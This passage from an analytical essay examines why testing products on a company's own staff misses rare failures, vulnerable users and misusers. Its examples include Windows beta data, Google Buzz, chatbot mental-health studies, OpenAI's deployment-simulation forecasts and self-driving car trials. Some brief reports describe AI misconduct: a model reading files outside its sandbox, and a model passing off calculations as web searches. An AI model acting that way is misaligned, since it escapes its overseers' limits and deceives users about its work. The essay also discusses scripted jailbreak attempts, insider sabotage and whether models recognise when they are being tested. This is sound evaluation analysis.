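The reduced number describes how precisely the chats measure a failure rate, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing a rare failure at all. In some cases, we can calculate that chance exactly. Suppose a failure affects one person in 10,000, because of something unusual in their work, and these people meet it in one chat in 100, so it occurs in one chat in a million overall. If 3,000 employees had 1,000 chats each, the simple formula would give a 95% chance of seeing it. The real chance is about 26%, which is the chance that at least one employee is affected. The correlation between a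 person's chats in this example is only 0.01, so even a weak correlation can make the simple formula badly wrong when each person has many chats.

Colleagues also share code, tools, permissions and advice on how to word requests, so a whole team may in effect repeat one person's experience. Similarly, if an engineer has agents run one task a thousand times in one environment, the company learns a lot about that task but little about any other. Staff can supply millions of runs, but those runs won't be independent unless the tasks really vary.

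### When staff differ from the public

Having more employees use a model, or having them use it more, does not correct for differences between the staff and the public. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time for light users and 5% of the time for heavy users. If 80% of the staff are light users, the company will measure a failure rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%. If only 40% of the public are light users, the public failure rate will be 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5%, or 3.4%. Doubling the staff with the same mix of users would only let the company measure the 1.8% more precisely.

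Reweighting corrects this error by adjusting a result from one group of users to reflect the make-up of another. Light users are twice as common among the company's staff as among the public, so the company counts each one as half a person. It counts each heavy user as three people. The corrected rate is 3.4%. This rate is less precise because much of it now depends on a few heavy users. For a staff of 3,000, the reweighted result is about as precise as one from 1,500 people drawn from the public.

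The repair also requires the company to know which differences between users affect the failure rate and how common each kind of user will be among the public, which may be hard to find out. The company must also assume that heavy users on its staff run into failures as often as heavy users elsewhere, which is doubtful if the employees know the model's weak spots.

Reweighting can't correct for a group with no members on the staff, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. Suppose 5% of the public belong to a third group that the model fails 20% of the time, and the rest are split between light and heavy users as before. The public's true failure rate is then about 4.2%. If nobody on the staff belongs to the third group, the corrected rate stays at 3.4%, and the error can't be detected from the staff data.

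### Microsoft's beta tests of Windows

Microsoft ran into this problem with Windows Vista, on millions of machines. *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2011) used more than three years of data from more than 3 million users, covering Vista, its large update SP1, and Windows 7. A Windows component recorded both failures and successful use on machines whose owners had agreed to send such data.

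The researchers focused on application crashes and on hangs, in which a program stops responding for at least five seconds and the user closes it. These failures were 20 to 50 times as common as crashes of the whole operating system. For each machine, the researchers measured failures per day over the first 15 days after installation. They dropped the top and bottom 1% of machines before averaging, partly because some beta machines ran automated tests that could produce huge numbers of failures.

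Microsoft made thousands of reliability fixes to Windows Vista as it moved from Beta 2 to a near-final release candidate and then to the finished product. Yet by Microsoft's own measurements, each version was less reliable than the one before.

The explanation was that people had used the versions differently. The researchers compared Beta 2 machines from June 2006 with machines running the released product in February 2007. They counted how many popular programs from outside Windows each machine ran, and how long it was switched on:

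| Use in the first 15 days | Vista Beta 2 | Released Vista |
|---|---|---|
| Ran no outside programs | 18% | 24% |
| Ran 1 to 3 | 45% | 6% |
| Ran 10 or more | 6% | 44% |
| Running for less than one day in total | 30% | 8% |

The 24% that ran nothing after release were probably demonstration machines in the first weeks of sales, and they disappeared from the data within a few months. Apart from these, use differed sharply between the beta and the release. Many beta testers installed Vista and barely used it, and other beta machines ran almost continuously with few programs, either idle or under automated tests. As use became more demanding, the software failed more often, even though it had improved.

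Vista SP1's release-candidate testers happened to use it much as later customers did, and its reliability hardly changed between the release candidate and the final release. With Windows 7, testers and customers again used the software differently, and the false decline in reliability came back.

To correct for this, the researchers sorted machines into ten clusters by number of programs and running time. They then resampled the beta machines until each cluster had the same share as in a reference group of ordinary users, and measured reliability on the adjusted sample. The false decline in Vista disappeared. The error in predicting application crashes fell from 48.5% to 21.9%, and the error for hangs fell from 50.6% to 12.6%. The often-quoted improvement of "up to 38%" is the drop for hangs in percentage points, a relative reduction of about three-quarters. For SP1, where usage already matched,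 the correction made little difference to the error for crashes and cut the error for hangs from 16.9% to 10.2%.

These are impressive gains from two simple facts about each machine. However, the reference group for Vista was people who used the finished product over a whole year, and no company has that information before release. For Windows 7, Microsoft used the previous version's customers as the reference, which is realistic, but Xue and colleagues report no comparable error figures for it. They also left out machines with less than 15 days of use, so the results omit some of the worst experiences, such as that of someone who gave up after a day because the display would not work.

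A companion study, *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011), examined in more detail which differences matter. It covered application crashes, application hangs and system crashes, again for millions of Windows users, and considered 18 characteristics of use. Five proved important: the number of programs, as in the earlier study; whether the manufacturer had installed Windows before selling the machine; whether Windows was the 64-bit version; and whether the user belonged to each of two language or regional groups. All five differed between beta testers and later customers, and adjusting for the differences improved the accuracy of Microsoft's predictions by about 59%.

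Most of these beta users were outsiders, so applying the results to a company's own staff is an inference. Employees would probably reveal even less, because they are likely to differ from customers more than volunteers from the public do. For example, an engineer who installs a test build on an office computer doesn't represent customers who bought a machine with Windows already installed. Staff based mostly in one country will also reveal little about users in other regions.

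Xue and colleagues say they have evidence that their correction is "not effective" for Microsoft employees who run unfinished versions of Windows, although they don't give the figures. They blame standardised hardware and software. The entire Windows organisation used a single anti-virus product, for instance, so reweighting could not show how Windows behaved with another. Employees at an AI company may likewise run their agents with the same tools and permissions. This uniformity matters more for an agent whose worst behaviour depends on what it can access than for a chat about history.

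An AI company could try the same correction, with the users of its previous public model as the reference group. It might match staff to those users by language, topic, session length and the share of work they give to agents. But Xue and colleagues warn that correcting for the wrong characteristics can make predictions more misleading than no correction. A model with new abilities will also attract new uses, and the previous model's users are a poor guide to those.

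*A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Regular Users* gives a clearer picture of how much of the public a large open beta can cover. It compared people who installed software from the security company ESET in 2015 and 2016. The cleaned data covered 576,170 installations and excluded ESET's own testers. Beta testers' hardware differed only slightly from that of regular users, and only 52 regular users, or 0.01%, had a combination of hardware and operating system that no beta tester had. The two groups differed more by country. Beta testers were much more often in Europe and South America, and regular users in Asia, Africa and Oceania.

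Some of the users also answered a questionnaire. When the researchers divided them by age, sex and education, two groups of women aged 71 to 80 appeared among regular users but not among testers. ESET had let anybody become a tester, and tens of thousands did. The study did not measure whether the software worked worse for the missing groups, but such open recruitment makes it at least possible to find out. A company that tests only on its own employees will usually have no one of that age.

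### Google Buzz

Google Buzz shows what can happen when a company releases a product to everyone after testing it only on staff. Buzz was a social network that Google built into Gmail in February 2010. It automatically set people up to follow the contacts they emailed and chatted with most, and it made those lists public by default, so anyone could see whom a user wrote to most often.

Google had tested Buzz on its more than 20,000 employees. But product manager Todd Jackson told the BBC, according to eWeek, that the company had skipped its Trusted Tester programme, which gives products to employees' friends and family before launch. Jackson conceded, TechRadar reported, that getting feedback from 20,000 colleagues was not quite the same as releasing Buzz to Gmail's users.

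The harm depended on who was in a person's inbox. Duncan, in Digital Trends, quotes an anonymous blogger whose third most frequent contact was an abusive former husband. Princeton CITP's *Google Buzz Kill* (2010) cites the writer Evgeny Morozov's warning that the Iranian or Chinese government could use the contact lists to discover activists' connections. Google received thousands of complaints, and the contacts at issue included former spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors.

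The number of testers alone does not explain the failure. If Google's 20,000 testers had been a random sample of email users, they would have had a 95% chance of including someone with any given problem that affects about one person in 6,700. Surely more people than that have a former spouse, a patient or a rival among their main contacts, and some of those people must have worked at Google. Perhaps the employees tried Buzz on work accounts, where the main contacts are colleagues. The digital-rights group EFF suggested that Google's staff were expert users who would go through the settings carefully, whereas a good privacy design has to work for people who don't. Someone at Google may also have objected and lost the argument.

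Google changed the design within days to let users see the suggested list and remove people before publishing it. One writer on Privacy Forum, an online discussion list, thought this speed mattered far more than the original mistake, since a company that never risks mistakes will rarely produce anything new. That is a fair defence of quick releases in general, but it is weaker in the blogger's case, because a new design can't undo what the wrong person has already read.

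In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that Google had used deceptive tactics and broken its own privacy promises when it launched Buzz. According to the complaint, some users who clicked "Nah, go to my inbox" were enrolled in parts of Buzz anyway, and those who joined were not adequately warned that their main contacts would become public. None of the charges concerned testing Buzz only on staff. Google settled without admitting a violation. The settlement, which the FTC later made final, required a comprehensive privacy programme and independent audits every two years for 20 years.

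VentureBeat reported that Jackson told a conference in Austin in March 2010 that Google would in future test new features before giving them to all customers at once. The company could already do that through its Trusted Tester programme, which included employees' friends and relatives. These testers are still a narrow slice of Gmail's users, but their inboxes would have been full of messages from people who did not work at Google.

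## Vulnerable users and misusers whom staff do not represent

Employees' friends and relatives make a test group more varied, but they will include few people in a mental-health crisis and hardly anyone who wants to use a chatbot for fraud or violence. The public includes many of both, so a company needs another way to learn how a model will respond to them.

### How the public differs from a workforce

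ChatGPT's users are younger than most workforces. Gizmodo reported that in a study of ChatGPT messages, which excluded users under 18, 46% came from people aged 18 to 25. OpenAI (2026) found that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of 2026, but that older people's share was growing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in its ranking of countries by messages per person in the second quarter. Engineers who write to a model only in English won't find out how it answers a frightened person writing in Spanish.

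People also use chatbots differently outside work. OpenAI's data show that people at work are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something, while outside work they mostly ask for information. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, advice on coping or similar help, rising to almost half among those in severe psychological distress. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the UK population, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps,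 so the makers of frontier models can't leave the problem to companion companies.

AI companies' staff are becoming less technical, which helps a little. Denain and Hutcheson, who analysed job postings for the research group Epoch AI, found that hiring for sales and related work had increased sharply at Anthropic and OpenAI. A salesperson probably knows less than a researcher about how models fail, and so is closer to an ordinary user. But salespeople are adults with jobs, who use the model on their employer's account.

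Companies don't employ 14-year-olds, so reweighting can't make up for their absence. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions. Isolated adults are also likely to be scarce among staff, who deal with colleagues on most working days. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites earlier research in which people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and those who did tended to have lower well-being.

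### People in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table applies these estimates to the 1.2 billion weekly users the company reported a year later and to the hypothetical staff of 3,000 used earlier, assuming the same rates in both groups.

| Possible sign in a person's chats | Share of weekly users | Among 1.2 billion users | Among 3,000 staff |
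|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | About 2 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 4 or 5 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 4 or 5 |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem, checking them with outside clinicians and searching real conversations for matches. The categories overlap, since one person can show several signs. OpenAI calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially, and it accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases. False alarms matter a great deal when the problems are so rare. If the search wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would come to 0.05% of users, most of the published figure for psychosis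 and mania. But the search will also have missed people who gave no clear sign. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, gives no newer estimates.

The figures are good enough to show how little a company would learn from its own workforce. The estimate of two to five affected employees is probably too high, because people in an acute crisis are often off work. Those at work have good reason not to mention it on a company account whose logs their colleagues may read. If one in ten mentioned it anyway, the company would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one case of possible psychosis or mania in a given week, and a 36% chance of seeing one of suicidal planning. A single case would be weak evidence of how reliably the model handles such conversations. If the model mishandled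 one in twenty, the company would need to see about 60 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

People can hide this kind of distress from those who know them best. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst. Before her death, she confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and assumed job hunting was the cause. An AI company could easily employ someone like her, and it would probably know even less about her distress than her parents did.

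A company can also miss such cases among the public if it isn't looking for them. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Looking for such cases also takes a lot of work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material.

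### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Emotional reliance develops over weeks and may look harmless in any single conversation. The most informative studies therefore follow people over time.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week experiment for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less with others and depended on the chatbot more, after adjustment for their scores at the start.

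However, participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so some may have chatted longer because their lives were getting worse. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. Dependence was low on average, at about 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5 after the first week.

This work gave OpenAI's own safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees said, in a report that MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reproduces, that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The company didn't take up the suggestion until months later. The criticism of the design was fair, but a break reminder takes little effort to add, so the company didn't need strong proof before trying one.

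Kirk and colleagues came closer to establishing cause and effect because they controlled the chatbot's behaviour. They found a direction in the internal state of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that increased or decreased its relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming experiences of its own or showing interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this direction to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

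In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people's sadness when conversations ended increased over the month, and it increased faster with the warmer models. 23% of people had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which can be an early sign of dependency. Warm models produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones. When the conversations were also about emotional matters rather than politics, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

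Using the warm models for a month did not measurably improve people's mental health or social lives. People assigned to emotional conversations ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. These effects are mild, and the 23% is not a rate of addiction. Some of it may reflect ordinary variation in how people fill in a weekly questionnaire. But moderately warm models produced the strongest attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

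Other studies are harder to interpret. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people who used AI for emotional purposes reported an 18% rise in withdrawal-related dependence, but a comparison group that used AI as usual reported an 18% rise in another kind of dependence, a sense of failing to cut down. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice and found that sustained use predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people. That fits the experiments, although lonely people may also turn to the service because they have lost other contacts.

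A staff phase often lasts four weeks or more, which is long enough for reliance to develop. But Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that early enthusiasm will mislead companies that ask employees whether they like the new model. OpenAI made this kind of mistake with an update to its GPT-4o model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

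In principle, 3,000 employees are enough to detect one additional case per 23 people. The company would have to randomly give half of them a warmer version of the model and survey everyone weekly. Employees would also have to discuss personal matters with the model and then tell their employer how sad they felt when the conversation ended, and few would probably answer honestly.

### Employees can be vulnerable too

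The people in these experiments were not especially fragile. Fang and colleagues' participants were 40 years old on average, and about half had full-time jobs. An AI company's staff will surely include people who are lonely, depressed or recovering from something, so one could argue that a staff phase does test the model on vulnerable people.

It's doubtful how much employees' greater knowledge of the system protects them. Most of Kirk and colleagues' participants did not believe that AI is conscious, and on average they regarded their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. But 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it at the end of the month, and people were about twice as likely to do so after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. An engineer's deeper knowledge may offer more protection than these members of the public had, but nobody seems to have shown that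 it does.

Heavy use at work may itself make employees dependent on a model. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, dependence increased more steeply with time spent on non-personal topics than on freely chosen ones. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent, and employees come to trust a model as it gets more of their work right. The heaviest user in the experiment averaged less than 28 minutes a day. An engineer may work with a model for most of the day, which is too far outside the range studied to predict the effect. Kirk and colleagues also found that heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or emotional support from it, although that doesn't show which came first.

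A company should count its employees among the people the model might harm, and an outside researcher could survey them without passing names to their managers. The results would help protect staff but would be less useful for predicting how the model affects the public, because a depressed employee with a salary, colleagues and some understanding of the model's faults is in a different position from a depressed teenager who has only the chatbot to talk to.

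### People who want to do harm

An AI company vets its employees before hiring them, knows who they are, and can read much of what they do with the model. Most have no interest in fraud, and any who did would have good reason not to commit it on a company account. So if nobody misuses a model while only staff can use it, the company has learned almost nothing about how easy it is to misuse.

A staff phase without fraud gives a company little evidence that a model is hard to misuse. Suppose the company thinks the model is equally likely to be easy or hard to use for fraud, there is a 1% chance that some employee will try it during the staff phase, and the company would notice a fraud that succeeded. The company is then certain to see no fraud if the model is hard to misuse, and has a 99% chance of seeing none if it is easy. By Bayes' rule, a phase without fraud should raise the company's confidence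 that the model is hard to misuse from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%.

Estimates of rare failures that assume ordinary requests also don't apply to misusers, who look for the wording most likely to work, try again when it fails, and share or sell what they find. If an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, ordinary users may never come across it, but a script can make 30,000 attempts in an afternoon, which gives it a 95% chance of at least one success. Outsiders have also tried to copy Anthropic's models by distillation, which its employees have no reason to do.

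The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that OpenAI employees saw a user's violent conversations and discussed whether to tell the police. Months later, a school shooting killed eight people and wounded at least 25, and police identified the user, an 18-year-old, as the suspect. This does not show that ChatGPT helped with the attack, but it does show that a company meets some kinds of users only after it opens a model to the public. Deciding what to do about such a user is hard, and testing the model on staff would not have prepared the company for it.

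Employees can misuse a model in ways that customers can't. Some have versions that comply with any request, and some can reach source code, training systems or the model's weights. A hostile insider could use a model to steal the code or weights, or to sabotage the next model. Such insiders are rare, but one could do more damage than most fraudsters, so the company needs security against its own staff during internal use. Even if that security works, the company won't learn from it how the model will fare against criminals who have only a chat window.

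Staff may even use a model without the safeguards meant to stop those criminals, as Anthropic's employees did with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had given some of those employees the classifiers that later protected Fable 5, it would have learned how often the classifiers block legitimate work, but much less about the attacks that get through, because the employees had little reason to attempt any.

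### Red-teaming and clinical tests

The most direct remedy is to have someone play the users whom staff do not represent. Red-teamers can imitate a fraudster, and clinicians can write messages a person with mania might send. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies, rated different models' replies and advised on its approach.

OpenAI then built tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of distress. On the test for psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. The score rose from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance, and from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide. The public had been using the August version for about two months before these results came out. OpenAI only then added tests for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies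 other than suicide to its standard set, so the August release had not depended on passing them.

The low scores make the model's treatment of the public look worse than it was, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The newer version's high scores may be somewhat inflated, since OpenAI trained it on the same guides to good and bad replies that it used for marking. Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

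Such tests can show, before anyone is hurt, that a model is capable of a terrible answer, but only if somebody has thought of the problem first. A test of one reply may also miss danger that becomes visible only gradually. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. In February 2026 it said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, though these still depend on what their designers expect a patient to say.

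### Recruited testers and trusted partners

A company can instead recruit outsiders who resemble its users, as the reliance experiments did. Those experiments also treated their participants carefully. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Fang and colleagues' participants gave informed consent and were paid $100. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. A developer could run a similar trial on a nearly finished model, with a comparison group using the previous one. The trial would take about a month, less time than Anthropic's staff spent with Mythos Preview before its announcement.

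This would probably reveal common, moderate harms better than any amount of staff use, but it would not reach the rarest cases. In a trial of 2,028 people at OpenAI's estimated rates, one or two would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Deliberately recruiting more such people would mean exposing ill people to a model whose effects on them are unknown. That might be defensible with clinicians present and a tested fallback, but it would be a clinical study and would need the protections of one. Recruitment doesn't work for criminals, because they will not agree to be studied.

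Trusted access solves a different problem by giving partners time to repair their software before the public has a similar model, as Project Glasswing did with Mythos Preview. Those repairs reduce the harm later attackers can do, even though no attackers take part in the program. Trusted access also puts the model into unfamiliar computer systems, which is how an outside partner caught Mythos 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox.

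The users in a trusted-access programme are mostly employees too. They are adults at work, on monitored accounts, and the developer has picked their employers for being responsible and secure. Going from 50 partners to 200 adds many more such users but almost none who are isolated, very young or dishonest. Months of trouble-free trusted access therefore give the developer good evidence about professional use, but little more evidence about everyone else than it had at the end of the staff phase.

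### Replaying past conversations

Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026, uses the public's conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply, which no user sees. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet, and other models count the known kinds. If OpenAI releases the model, it repeats the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

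Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tools. In 13 cases, the frequency of misbehaviour changed by at least half and OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also gave a forecast. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the simulation's estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate.

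The method is less impressive when compared with simply assuming that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was not more accurate on average. It did better in the 11 categories where the rates really changed, where it was more accurate in 8, and those are the cases in which a company most needs a warning. It also made one very large error, predicting that GPT-5.4 would pass off calculations as web searches 1.7 times per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can presumably reduce.

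Models are also much less likely to recognise a replay as a test. When asked to judge, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% each of real and simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 99% of ordinary test transcripts.

Developers can use the same method before staff get a model. OpenAI replayed about 120,000 agent runs from its own employees, with another model simulating the files, programs and websites the agent would have used. Unlike a recording, the simulator can respond when the new model does something different. At first, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got access to the original run, the matching code and other records, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

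For vulnerable users, Deployment Simulation is a large improvement on staff use because the sample includes what distressed people actually wrote. However, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. It also estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model answered 5% of those badly, the failures would make up one message in 200,000, exactly at the limit. A company could measure rarer failures by replaying only conversations that its search for distress had flagged, but it would then leave out any that the search had missed.

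Williams and colleagues also excluded from their sample employees' chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that reaches the model directly instead of through ChatGPT. They left out Temporary Chats and everyone who had refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with painful secrets may well choose these settings. Outside researchers can't easily check the results on private conversations, but they can replay public ones. With 100,000 chats from the public WildChat collection, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

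Each replay also stops after one reply. OpenAI found little improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but those experiments measured the kinds of misbehaviour it was already tracking. A single reply can't show whether a lonely person will come back every night for a month, whether a delusion will grow as the model goes along with it, or what a fraudster will do after a refusal. Fraudsters who rephrased a request ten times for the old model will do the same for the new one, adapting to its replies. If the new model has abilities the old one lacked, they will also ask for things that appear in no past conversation.

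## What employee phases in self-driving cars caught and missed

Employees are poor stand-ins for fraudsters or lonely teenagers, but they are good enough for testing whether people will keep watching a machine that seems to work. Google tested this with dozens of its own staff in 2012 and 2013, found that they did not reliably keep watching, and gave up a product it had already named.

### Google's commuting test

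Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016, had software that could drive a Lexus along a motorway. Google first planned to sell it as driver assistance, with a person supervising at the wheel. To learn what people outside the team thought of it, Google lent cars to employees with long commutes. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the arrangement. The volunteers drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They could take their hands off the wheel, but they signed forms promising to pay constant attention and be ready to take over. They knew that cameras in the car were filming them and that anyone who broke the rules would lose the car.

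The volunteers loved Google's autopilot feature, and one woman said it gave her the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But cameras filmed volunteers texting and putting on make-up, and one man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Google ended the test after a few weeks. In a speech published by Waymo (2019), its chief executive John Krafcik said that a driver falling asleep at 56 mph (90 km/h) finally prompted the decision. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that within a couple of days of the nap, Google decided to work only on cars that never need a human to take over.

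Krafcik joined in 2015, so he was retelling other people's experience, and the company's 2015 account leaves out the sleeping driver. That account also gives a second motive for the decision, to carry people who cannot drive. The test may therefore have settled an argument already under way, but it clearly and quickly revealed a serious problem.

A small trial could reveal this behaviour because it was common. If one driver in ten would do something dangerous within a few weeks, a group of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one who does. The volunteers also came from outside the project, so they didn't know the system's weak spots as its builders did, and they used the cars for their own journeys, including when they were tired or had phones to charge.

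A survey alone would have misled Google, since everyone reported a better commute, but the cameras showed that employees were inattentive. People usually behave better when they know someone may be watching, so the footage probably understates how inattentive ordinary buyers would have been. Google's managers were also willing to stop. It helped that nobody outside the company was paying for the product yet and that Google's other work did not depend on it. Stopping would be harder for an AI company whose staff write most of their code with the model under test.

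The test did a poor job of containing the risk. Google learned about its sleeping driver from a recording, too late to wake the driver, and the other people on that motorway hadn't agreed to take part. Google wrote about the inattention in October 2015 but didn't show the public the films until two years later. By then Joshua Brown had died in a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's motorway driver-assistance system. Business Insider's *Waymo CEO John Krafcik explains why systems like Tesla's Autopilot could be a 'big problem'* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the US, found that Autopilot contributed to the crash by letting Brown go for long periods without steering or watching the road. Tesla might well have ignored the films, but regulators and buyers could have used them.

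### The death of Hans von Ohain

Tesla also gives new software to its staff early. The Washington Post's *Tesla worker killed in fiery crash may be first ‘Full Self-Driving’ fatality* (2024) quotes Elon Musk, the chief executive, saying that employees would get one version first and other people would get it "as confidence grows". Despite its name, Full Self-Driving requires the driver to stay ready to take over.

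Hans von Ohain, who recruited engineers for Tesla, got the system free through his employee discount when customers paid $10,000. His widow, Nora Bass, said he used it nearly every time he drove. One afternoon in 2022 he and a friend, Erik Rossiter, went to play golf near Denver. Rossiter recalls that the car kept swerving on the mountain bends and that von Ohain kept pulling it back, saying this happened every now and then. On the way home the car left the road, hit a tree and caught fire. Rossiter got out, but von Ohain died.

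It is still unknown whether the software was driving. Rossiter told emergency responders that the car had been using an "auto-drive feature". Robert Madden, the police sergeant in charge of the investigation, found no skid marks and saw signs that the motor had kept turning the wheels after the impact. He thought this evidence fitted Rossiter's account. Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, that a driver-assistance feature had been in use at least 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA could not establish whether the feature was Full Self-Driving or Autopilot.

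However, von Ohain had a blood alcohol level of 0.26, more than three times the legal limit. Rossiter had drunk about as much and remembers only fragments. The fire made the car's data unrecoverable, and Tesla said it had received none over the air. Musk later said that von Ohain had never downloaded Full Self-Driving, but Gizmodo noted that he offered no evidence, and his statement is hard to reconcile with what Bass and Rossiter describe. Madden closed the case without determining the software's role, though Teslarati quoted him as saying that von Ohain was under the influence and that his driving caused his death.

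Alcohol alone could explain the crash, or a software fault could have made the car swerve when the driver was too drunk to correct it. Rossiter's account can't settle which, even if it is sincere. Fortune (2026) reported that a driver who crashed in Texas told police the self-driving software was on, but investigators found that he had overridden it by flooring the accelerator.

Customers also had Full Self-Driving by 2022, so this was not strictly a staff-only phase. Still, von Ohain was an employee using unfinished software every day, on the kind of road Tesla's manuals warned about, and a company would want to hear about that experience. He had come to regard the swerving as normal. Tesla gave him the software as a perk, whereas Google gave its volunteers theirs on conditions, with cameras and a penalty. Electrek's *Tesla worker died in horrible crash on Full Self-Driving beta* argues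 that an employee should have known to stay attentive. According to Bass, von Ohain did know, but his focus flagged anyway. A company that doesn't look at how employees use a system gets their enthusiasm and mileage, but may first learn about misuse from a crash. Tesla learned very little from this one because the data were gone.

### Employees as passengers

An employee riding in a robotaxi has nothing to supervise. Waymo brings in its staff mainly when it removes the human specialist from behind the wheel. Employees were the first passengers when it began driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022, although selected residents had already been testing the service for six months, according to Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022). Driverless motorway rides also went to employees first, in Phoenix from January 2024. The public got access in three areas in November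 2025, after "millions of miles" with employees and guests, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025).

Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’* contrasted this methodical approach with the troubles of Waymo's rival Cruise, which had to halt its California operations in 2023 after a string of safety concerns. Waymo's staff phases have since become shorter, at least in new cities. In July 2026, Begeek's *Les robotaxis de Waymo avancent vers une autonomie complète* reported that driverless rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver would go to employees first. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service was open to the public in three of the four by 2 September. Those eight weeks were in summer, so employees riding in Denver cannot have tested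 the cars in snow.

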